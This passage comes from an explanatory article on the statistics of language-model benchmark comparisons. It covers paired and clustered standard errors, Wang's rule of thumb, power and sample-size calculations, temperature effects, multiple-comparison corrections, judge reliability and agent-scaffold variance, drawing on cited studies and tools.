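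Miller illustrates the paired analysis with two invented models, "Galleon" and "Dreadnought", which a company is considering for coding and mathematical work. The company tests them on HumanEval, MGSM and MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Dreadnought scores higher on two of the three, by slightly larger margins than Galleon's lead on the other.

| Benchmark | Questions | Galleon | Dreadnought | Galleon's lead (paired SE) | 95% interval | Correlation |
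|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 65.5% | 63.0% | +2.5 (0.7) | +1.2 to +3.8 | 0.50 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 83.6% | 86.7% | −3.1 (2.1) | −7.2 to +1.0 | 0.64 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 75.3% | 78.0% | −2.7 (1.7) | −6.1 to +0.7 | 0.37 |

Only Galleon's win on MATH is statistically significant. Dreadnought's 3.1-point lead on HumanEval is larger, but HumanEval has only 164 questions, so the confidence interval for the difference is more than eight points wide. The paper's first table misprints Dreadnought's HumanEval score as 87.7%, but the later tables and the 3.1-point gap imply 86.7%.

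The MGSM row uses a version of the paired formula that allows for clusters, since each problem appears in ten languages:

SE_paired, clustered = √(Σ (dᵢ − d̄)(dⱼ − d̄)) / n

This is the clustered standard error from the previous section, with differences in place of scores and the simple SE² term included in the sum. Without the clustering adjustment, each model's standard error would be 0.9 points instead of about 1.6, the paired standard error would be about 1.0, and Dreadnought's lead on MGSM would be significant. Pairing narrows all three intervals but doesn't change which leads are significant, because Galleon's lead on MATH would also be significant in an unpaired test.

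Galleon is better at MATH, but the three results together do not favor either model. For a simple overall comparison, Wang recommends adding the z-scores from the separate benchmarks and dividing by the square root of their number. The z-scores here are about +3.6, −1.5 and −1.6, which combine to only +0.3. Miller suggests that a careful analyst would tend to conclude that Galleon is the better model overall, but that conclusion is too strong. The intervals for HumanEval and MGSM lie mostly on Dreadnought's side, and the fact that Dreadnought's leads are not significant is not evidence that the models are tied on those benchmarks.

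### What real comparisons look like

A paired test requires question-level results for both models. In *Eval-Arena*, Wang, Gu, Madaan and colleagues (2024) collected more than a million such results and ran the sign test on thousands of pairs of models. Whenever two models had roughly similar accuracy, the weaker one beat the stronger one on some questions, and their results differed on at least about 20 questions. The p-value was largely predictable from the benchmark and the gap in accuracy, regardless of which models were compared.

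The prediction is better on large benchmarks. In *Eval-Arena*'s summary table, the smallest significant gap on HumanEval was 4.9 points and the largest non-significant one was 9.8, so significance depended on the pair of models for gaps in that range. On GSM8K, the range was 1.5 to 2.6 points. On MMLU, every gap up to 0.8 points was non-significant and every gap of 0.9 points or more was significant.

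Wang developed this into a method called all-pairs comparison and applied it to more than 100,000 pairs. The method computes the paired standard error for every pair of models on a benchmark and plots it against accuracy. It leaves out pairs whose scores are more than five standard errors apart, since those models clearly differ. When models answer each question several times, it also separates question-sampling error from answer-sampling noise. The data include public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, with one answer per task, and about 1,000 answers per model to each question in MATH-500.

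On most benchmarks the paired standard errors lie close to a single curve:

SE_paired ≈ √(p(1−p)/n)

This is the standard error of one model's own score. The unpaired standard error for two models of similar accuracy is √2 times as large, so the rule is equivalent to assuming that the correlation is usually about 0.5, the middle of the range that Anthropic reports. In the worked example above, setting p to the average of 81.5% gives 1.23 points, slightly more than the actual 1.14.

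To explain the pattern, Wang assumes that both models have the same probability u of answering a given question correctly, and that u varies across questions according to a Beta(p, 1−p) distribution. This distribution is U-shaped, meaning that many questions are almost always or almost never solved. The variance of u is p(1−p)/2. Since the models share u but answer independently, this is also the covariance between their scores. It is half of each model's total variance, p(1−p), so the correlation is exactly 0.5. Wang found that the distribution fits real question-level accuracies well.

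The model is too simple in assuming that the two language models have the same chance of answering any given question correctly. Under that assumption, a different set of questions would never change the expected gap, and all of the noise in a paired comparison would come from answer sampling. The measurements also show some question-sampling error, though it is usually smaller. On MATH-500, its standard error was typically less than half that of the answer-sampling noise.

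Wang gives these figures for two models with accuracies of about 50% on HumanEval. "Averaging" means using each model's average score over many attempts at each question, which removes most of the answer-sampling noise.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed for significance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, with averaging | 4 | 8 |
| Paired | 4 | 8 |
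| Paired, with averaging | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Pairing and averaging each remove about half of the variance on their own. Together they remove much more, because each removes a different part.

The contrast is larger for closely related models. Wang's results page from February 2026 includes 150 models from training runs on SWE-bench Verified. For a single model, the standard error was 2.2 points, and the question-sampling part was 1.8. For the difference between two models, the total was 1.9 points, but the question-sampling part was only 0.22, or little more than 1% of the variance. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 software tasks, the total for the difference was 1.5 points and the question-sampling part was 0.25. These models share much of their training, so they tend to have trouble with the same tasks. The question-sampling part would probably be larger for two models from different developers,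 which would have less in common.

In one of the paper's comparisons, two training runs started from the same checkpoint, and one scored higher than the other on SWE-bench Verified throughout. An unpaired analysis did not detect a significant difference. A paired analysis gave a z-score of 1.7, just short of significance, and averaging the results of five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. Every point on a graph of the two runs' scores uses the same 500 tasks, so even a consistent lead can't reveal question-sampling error. Wang considers such a graph a fair guide only when answer-sampling noise dominates, as it does here.

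### Where the rule breaks down

The rule fails on multiple-choice benchmarks when models are close to guessing. Two models that guess at random don't tend to get the same questions right, so the correlation between their scores is near zero. The paired standard error is then close to the unpaired one, about 1.4 times what the rule predicts. This affects small or early-stage models on MMLU more than frontier models.

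Which of the two kinds of noise is larger depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. On CRUXEval, a benchmark about predicting what short programs do, answer-sampling noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and question-sampling noise was larger at 0.2. The total stayed about the same, so the rule still held. Wang notes an exception for models that reason step by step at low temperature, and says more data is needed. Two submissions to SWE-bench Verified also departed from the curve. They came from a system that applied a fixed filter instead of drawing a new answer from its model.

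A more serious limitation is that none of these figures allow for clusters. Wang acknowledges on the results page that SWE-bench has related questions and that correcting for them might widen the intervals. Qiu estimated that clustering makes the standard error of a typical SWE-bench Verified score about one and a half times as large, but that factor can't simply be applied to differences between models. If a repository is hard for both models, much of that difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Any tendency for one model to do better than the other on particular repositories remains, and measuring it requires the clustered formula and the task-level results. Wang's data also come only from benchmarks that score answers for correctness, so the rule may not hold for other kinds of evaluation.

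### When only headline scores are available

Developers often publish only the two percentages, but a reader can still use the rule of thumb to judge roughly whether the gap is significant. Suppose two models score 80% and 77% on SWE-bench Verified. With p at 78.5% and n at 500, the paired standard error is about 1.8 points. The gap would have to be about 3.6 points to be significant, so three points is probably not enough.

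The correlation is uncertain. If both scores have a standard error of SE and a correlation of r, the paired standard error is SE × √(2(1−r)). Over Anthropic's range, the gap needed for significance in this example goes from 2.8 points at a correlation of 0.7 to 4.3 points at 0.3. A reader can therefore treat a gap above 4.3 points as significant and one below 2.8 as unresolved, provided that clustering does not add much. Whether a gap between those values is significant depends on results that the reader doesn't have. The higher correlation is more plausible for closely related models, since Wang's figures for training runs on this benchmark imply about 0.63.

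A simpler check for short benchmarks is to count the questions separating the two models. With one attempt per question, a lead of fewer than six questions cannot be significant at the 5% level in an exact sign test, even if the leading model is correct on every question where only one model is. Six questions are 3.0 points on GPQA Diamond, 3.7 on HumanEval and 20 on a single year of the AIME. Most leads have to be larger to be significant, because the trailing model is usually correct on some questions that the leading model gets wrong.

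Published error bars add little when each answer is scored right or wrong, since anyone can calculate them from the accuracy and the number of questions. Wang makes this criticism of the Llama 3 report, whose intervals on HumanEval are around ±7 points. If a reader combines two of these intervals without pairing the results by question, a difference has to be about ten points to be significant, and many of the differences in the report are smaller. Some of them might be significant in a paired test.

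Miller asks developers to publish paired differences with their standard errors and the correlations between models. A developer can't do this for a competitor's model without that model's answer to each question, so Wang wants the people who run benchmarks and leaderboards to do it. SWE-bench already releases results for individual tasks, and anyone can use them to count the tasks that only one of two submissions solved.

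## How many questions are needed to detect a difference

A significance test can find a difference between two equally good models (a false positive) or fail to find a real difference (a miss). The usual z-score threshold of 1.96 limits the false positive rate to 5%, but the miss rate depends on the size of the true difference and the number of questions. Power is the probability of detecting a true difference of a given size, and researchers conventionally aim for 80%.

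Suppose one model is truly two points better than another on questions like those in GPQA Diamond, and both score around 90%. With 198 questions, the paired standard error is about 2.1 points by Wang's rule of thumb, so the observed gap must exceed 4.2 points to be significant. This happens only about 15% of the time, and when it does, the observed gap is at least double the true one. An evaluator with a small benchmark will miss most small improvements and overestimate the ones that turn out significant.

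Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) warned about this four years before Miller, in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. For each task in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, they estimated the smallest improvement on the best existing model that a significance test would detect with 80% power, and compared it with the average improvement in papers that claimed a new record. On WNLI, which has 147 test examples, the smallest detectable improvement was 5.3 points and the average claimed improvement was 1.7. The average was also too small to detect with 80% power on two tasks with over 1,700 examples each, MRPC (0.6 points against the 1.6 needed) and SST-2 (0.6 against 1.0). Most of the papers reported no significance test, and Card and colleagues estimated that only about half of the claimed improvements would have passed one.

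### The sample-size formula

Let δ be the true difference between two models and SE the paired standard error. Over many sets of questions, the observed gaps form a bell curve centered on δ with a standard deviation of SE. A gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 SE. For 80% of the curve to lie above that threshold, its center has to be 0.84 SE higher still, so

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a test can reliably detect. It is larger than the smallest statistically significant observed gap, because a test would miss a true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors half the time.

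Miller divides the variance behind SE into three parts:

SE = √((ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / n)

Here ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' expected scores. σ²_A and σ²_B are the average variances between attempts at the same question, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question. Substituting this into the first equation and solving for n gives the number of questions:

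n = 2.8² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

An evaluator can estimate the variances from earlier results that include several answers per question. Kotawala describes the formula as one for unpaired comparisons, but ω² includes the covariance between the models.

As an example, Miller calculates how many questions are needed to detect a 3-point difference, assuming no answer-sampling noise and an ω² of 1/9. The formula gives 969, and Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. The 1/9 comes from the arithmetic slip described in the previous section. The correct value, 1/12, gives 727 questions.

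The assumption of no answer-sampling noise matters more. With one right-or-wrong answer per question, the same example would need about 3,600 questions. Real models' answers agree more often than the example implies, so Wang's rule of thumb gives lower figures of about 2,200 questions at 50% accuracy and 800 at 90%. A thousand questions is therefore enough to detect a 3-point difference between models near 90% accuracy, but not between models near 50%.

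Kotawala checked this kind of calculation on three real pairs of models whose scores were 6 to 10 points apart. For each pair, Kotawala randomly drew the recommended number of questions 1,000 times, and the test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the draws.

The table applies the formula to existing benchmarks, using Wang's rule for the paired standard error and assuming independent questions with one answer each.

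| Benchmark | Minimum detectable effect at 90% accuracy | At 50% accuracy | Power to detect a 3-point difference at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.7 points | 1.2 points | over 99% |
| GSM8K | 2.3 | 3.9 | 95% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3.8 | 6.3 | 61% |
| GPQA Diamond | 6.0 | 10.0 | 29% |
| HumanEval | 6.6 | 10.9 | 25% |

The calculation can also save money by showing when fewer questions are enough. An evaluator who only needs to detect differences of at least two points between models scoring near 90% needs about 1,800 questions, or roughly an eighth of MMLU chosen at random.

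### Repeated answers

When a benchmark can't grow, the evaluator can ask each question several times and average the results. This divides the answer-sampling noise by the number of answers, K. Miller works through a case in which a model's chance of solving a question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average variance between attempts is 1/6, so

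variance with K answers = variance with one answer × (1 + 2/K) / 3

Two answers per question reduce the variance by a third, and four reduce it by half. Adding more answers can never reduce it by more than two thirds. The limit is lower for models that answer more consistently, and was about a quarter for the median model in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

Repeating questions helps more when the comparison is paired. In Miller's example of a paired comparison on 198 questions (the size of GPQA Diamond), sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5, or from about 12.9 to 6.8 with the corrected variance. Using the same 1,980 answers on 1,980 different questions would lower it to about 4 points, so new questions are the better choice when they are available at a similar cost.

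### Token probabilities and temperature

If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the evaluator can remove all the answer-sampling noise with one run. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a probability for every possible next token. The evaluator can use the probability of the correct letter as the score, for example 0.7 instead of 0 or 1, because this probability is the question's expected score. This doesn't work for models that reason before answering, because the probability of the final letter depends on the reasoning the model wrote in that run.

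Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. Suppose the model's chance of being right on a true-or-false test is again spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model always picks its most likely next token, so it is always right on questions where that chance was above one half and always wrong on the others. This triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a single run is still 1/4, but repeated answers can no longer reduce it.

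Setting the temperature to zero can also change the score. If the model's chances of answering each question correctly range evenly from one third to 1, it averages 67% at normal temperature and 75% at temperature zero, even though the model is the same. Temperature zero doesn't guarantee repeatable results either. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which differences in computing infrastructure alone gave accuracy a standard deviation of up to nine points at that setting.

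### Leaderboards and many comparisons

Kotawala applied the sample-size formula to public leaderboards by treating each observed gap as the true difference and calculating how many questions would be needed to detect it with 80% power. A comparison counted as unresolved if the benchmark had fewer questions than that. On the Open LLM Leaderboard v1, 11 of 40 comparisons between five small open models were unresolved. These were all seven comparisons with gaps of up to 2 points and four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points. All 23 comparisons with gaps above 5 points were resolved.

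On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with 12,032 questions, four of the nine adjacent pairs in the top ten were unresolved. The seventh and eighth models were 0.91 points apart, and detecting that difference would take about 4,600 questions. The eighth and ninth were 0.86 points apart, but detecting that difference would take about 13,100, mainly because their answers were less correlated. Treating the 14 subject categories as clusters raised the number of unresolved pairs to six, including one with a gap of 6.6 points that came mostly from particular subjects. The count of four seems more appropriate for a benchmark whose subjects are fixed.

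"Unresolved" covers more pairs than "not significant", because it applies to any pair with a z-score below 2.8. Kotawala acknowledges that, for a single pair, the label gives no information beyond the p-value. The observed gap is a noisy estimate of the true one, so the required number of questions is very uncertain when the gap is close to zero.

Readers of a leaderboard may also make many comparisons at once. Among 40 tests of equally good models, two would be significant on average at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 40 tests, this raises the z-score needed for significance from 1.96 to 3.23 and multiplies the number of questions needed by 2.1. With this correction, 14 of the 40 comparisons were unresolved. Holm's correction gives the same protection against false positives and loses somewhat less power. It compares the smallest p-value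 with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) compared the MMLU scores of nine models in the Llama 3 report, using Holm's correction for all 36 possible pairs. Three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking, of 0.8 to 1.3 points, were not significant after the correction. The test was unpaired because only the overall percentages were public. If the models' answers had a typical correlation of 0.5, a paired test would probably find all three gaps significant even after the correction.

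*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) uses such tests to compute an interval for each model's rank. If two of 15 models are significantly better than a given model and nine are significantly worse, its rank is between third and sixth. The paper used MMLU results for 15 models, with 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt. Each model had a clear rank when every answer was treated as an independent observation, but when the subjects were treated as the sample, the intervals overlapped and three different models could have been fourth.

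The first version counts 100 wordings of one question as 100 questions, and the second applies to new subjects. For new questions in the same 57 subjects, the intervals would probably lie between the two. Neuhof and Benjamini also tested whether one model was more than two points better than another, and the intervals then overlapped in every version. With enough questions, even differences too small to matter in practice become statistically significant.

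### Where more questions stop helping

Adding questions reduces the standard error toward zero only if the error comes entirely from the questions and the model's answers. This condition is nearly met on MMLU, where Messing found that differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance of an average score, and differences between prompt wordings less than 3%. Scores that depend on a judge or on additional software have errors that more questions can't remove.

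Many benchmarks of open-ended writing use another language model as a judge. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected 350,000 judgments in which up to nine judges scored answers from 0 to 5. Judges differed in which systems they favored, and each judge's preferences affect every question in the same direction. The error formula divides the variance from these preferences by the number of judges but not by the number of questions.

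Anand measures reliability as the share of the variance in systems' average scores that reflects real differences between them, with 0.8 as the usual target. On questions from MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, a single judge could reach at most 0.60, even with unlimited questions. That estimate used all nine judges, including a deliberately weak one. With only the six current models as judges, the limit was just under 0.80, and it was between 0.83 and 0.93 on the other three question sets. Reliability also depended on the scoring instructions. Under MT-Bench's own instructions, two judges with 30 questions were as reliable as one judge with 77.

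The median improvement in 60 published comparisons was 0.28 points on the 0-to-5 scale. Anand estimated that the smallest difference a single judge could detect at the benchmarks' usual sizes was larger, at 0.41 to 1.24 points. Those thresholds are for significance at the 5% level, so the differences needed for 80% power would be larger. They are also based on Anand's own scoring instructions, which were less precise than MT-Bench's.

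Asking a judge which of two answers is better raised the limit to 0.99, almost removing it. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so evaluators have to present each pair in both orders.

Tests of AI agents have a similar problem with scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyzed nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Rankings of particular combinations of model and scaffold were very reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99 on the same kind of scale. The reliability of rankings of the models themselves ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, because some models did better with one scaffold and others with another. An unlimited number of similar tasks would raise these figures by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 web-browsing tasks,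 reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

Most of these benchmarks had results from only two scaffolds, so the estimates for individual benchmarks are very uncertain. The conclusion also depends on the purpose of the test. More tasks will help a company choosing a complete product, because it can treat the scaffold as part of what it is buying. For ranking models on agent tasks in general, Hardy and colleagues recommend spreading the tasks over more benchmarks. They projected that using nine benchmarks instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

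More data can narrow the interval around the wrong value, as with a biased choice of questions. Messing simulated evaluations that used one judge and one prompt to score matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The target was the average result over three judges and five prompts. The intervals contained this average reasonably often with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

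### What developers report

Miller wants evaluators to do the power calculation before they run a benchmark, and to skip the benchmark if it can't detect the difference they care about. Even simple error bars have been uncommon. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Anand found a higher share, 46%, among papers from 2024 to 2026 that used a language model as judge to compare systems. The two reviews cover different kinds of papers, so the difference is weak evidence that practice has improved.

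Published intervals often leave out question-sampling error. According to Messing, OpenAI based the intervals in its August 2025 GPT-5 system card on repeated attempts at each problem, and warned there that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". The agent benchmarks MLE-bench and PaperBench also report only variation between runs. Such intervals are suitable for benchmark accuracy but too narrow for generalized accuracy.

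The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, shows the same kind of interval. Four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models have published intervals that don't overlap. When Messing also allowed for variation between tasks and between scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Some of these pairs may still differ, because requiring no overlap is too strict a test.

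Free software now does most of the calculations. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, has a built-in function for the simple standard error. Chandrahas's evalci, a Python library from July 2026, takes a table with one row per question and model. It computes Wilson intervals, paired tests, clustered intervals and Holm's correction, and reads the output of two widely used evaluation programs. Its standard power calculation treats the two models' results as independent, which usually overstates the number of questions needed for a paired comparison. evalci also has a simulation option that accounts for correlation between the results, and Kotawala's package, llm-power, uses the paired variance directly.
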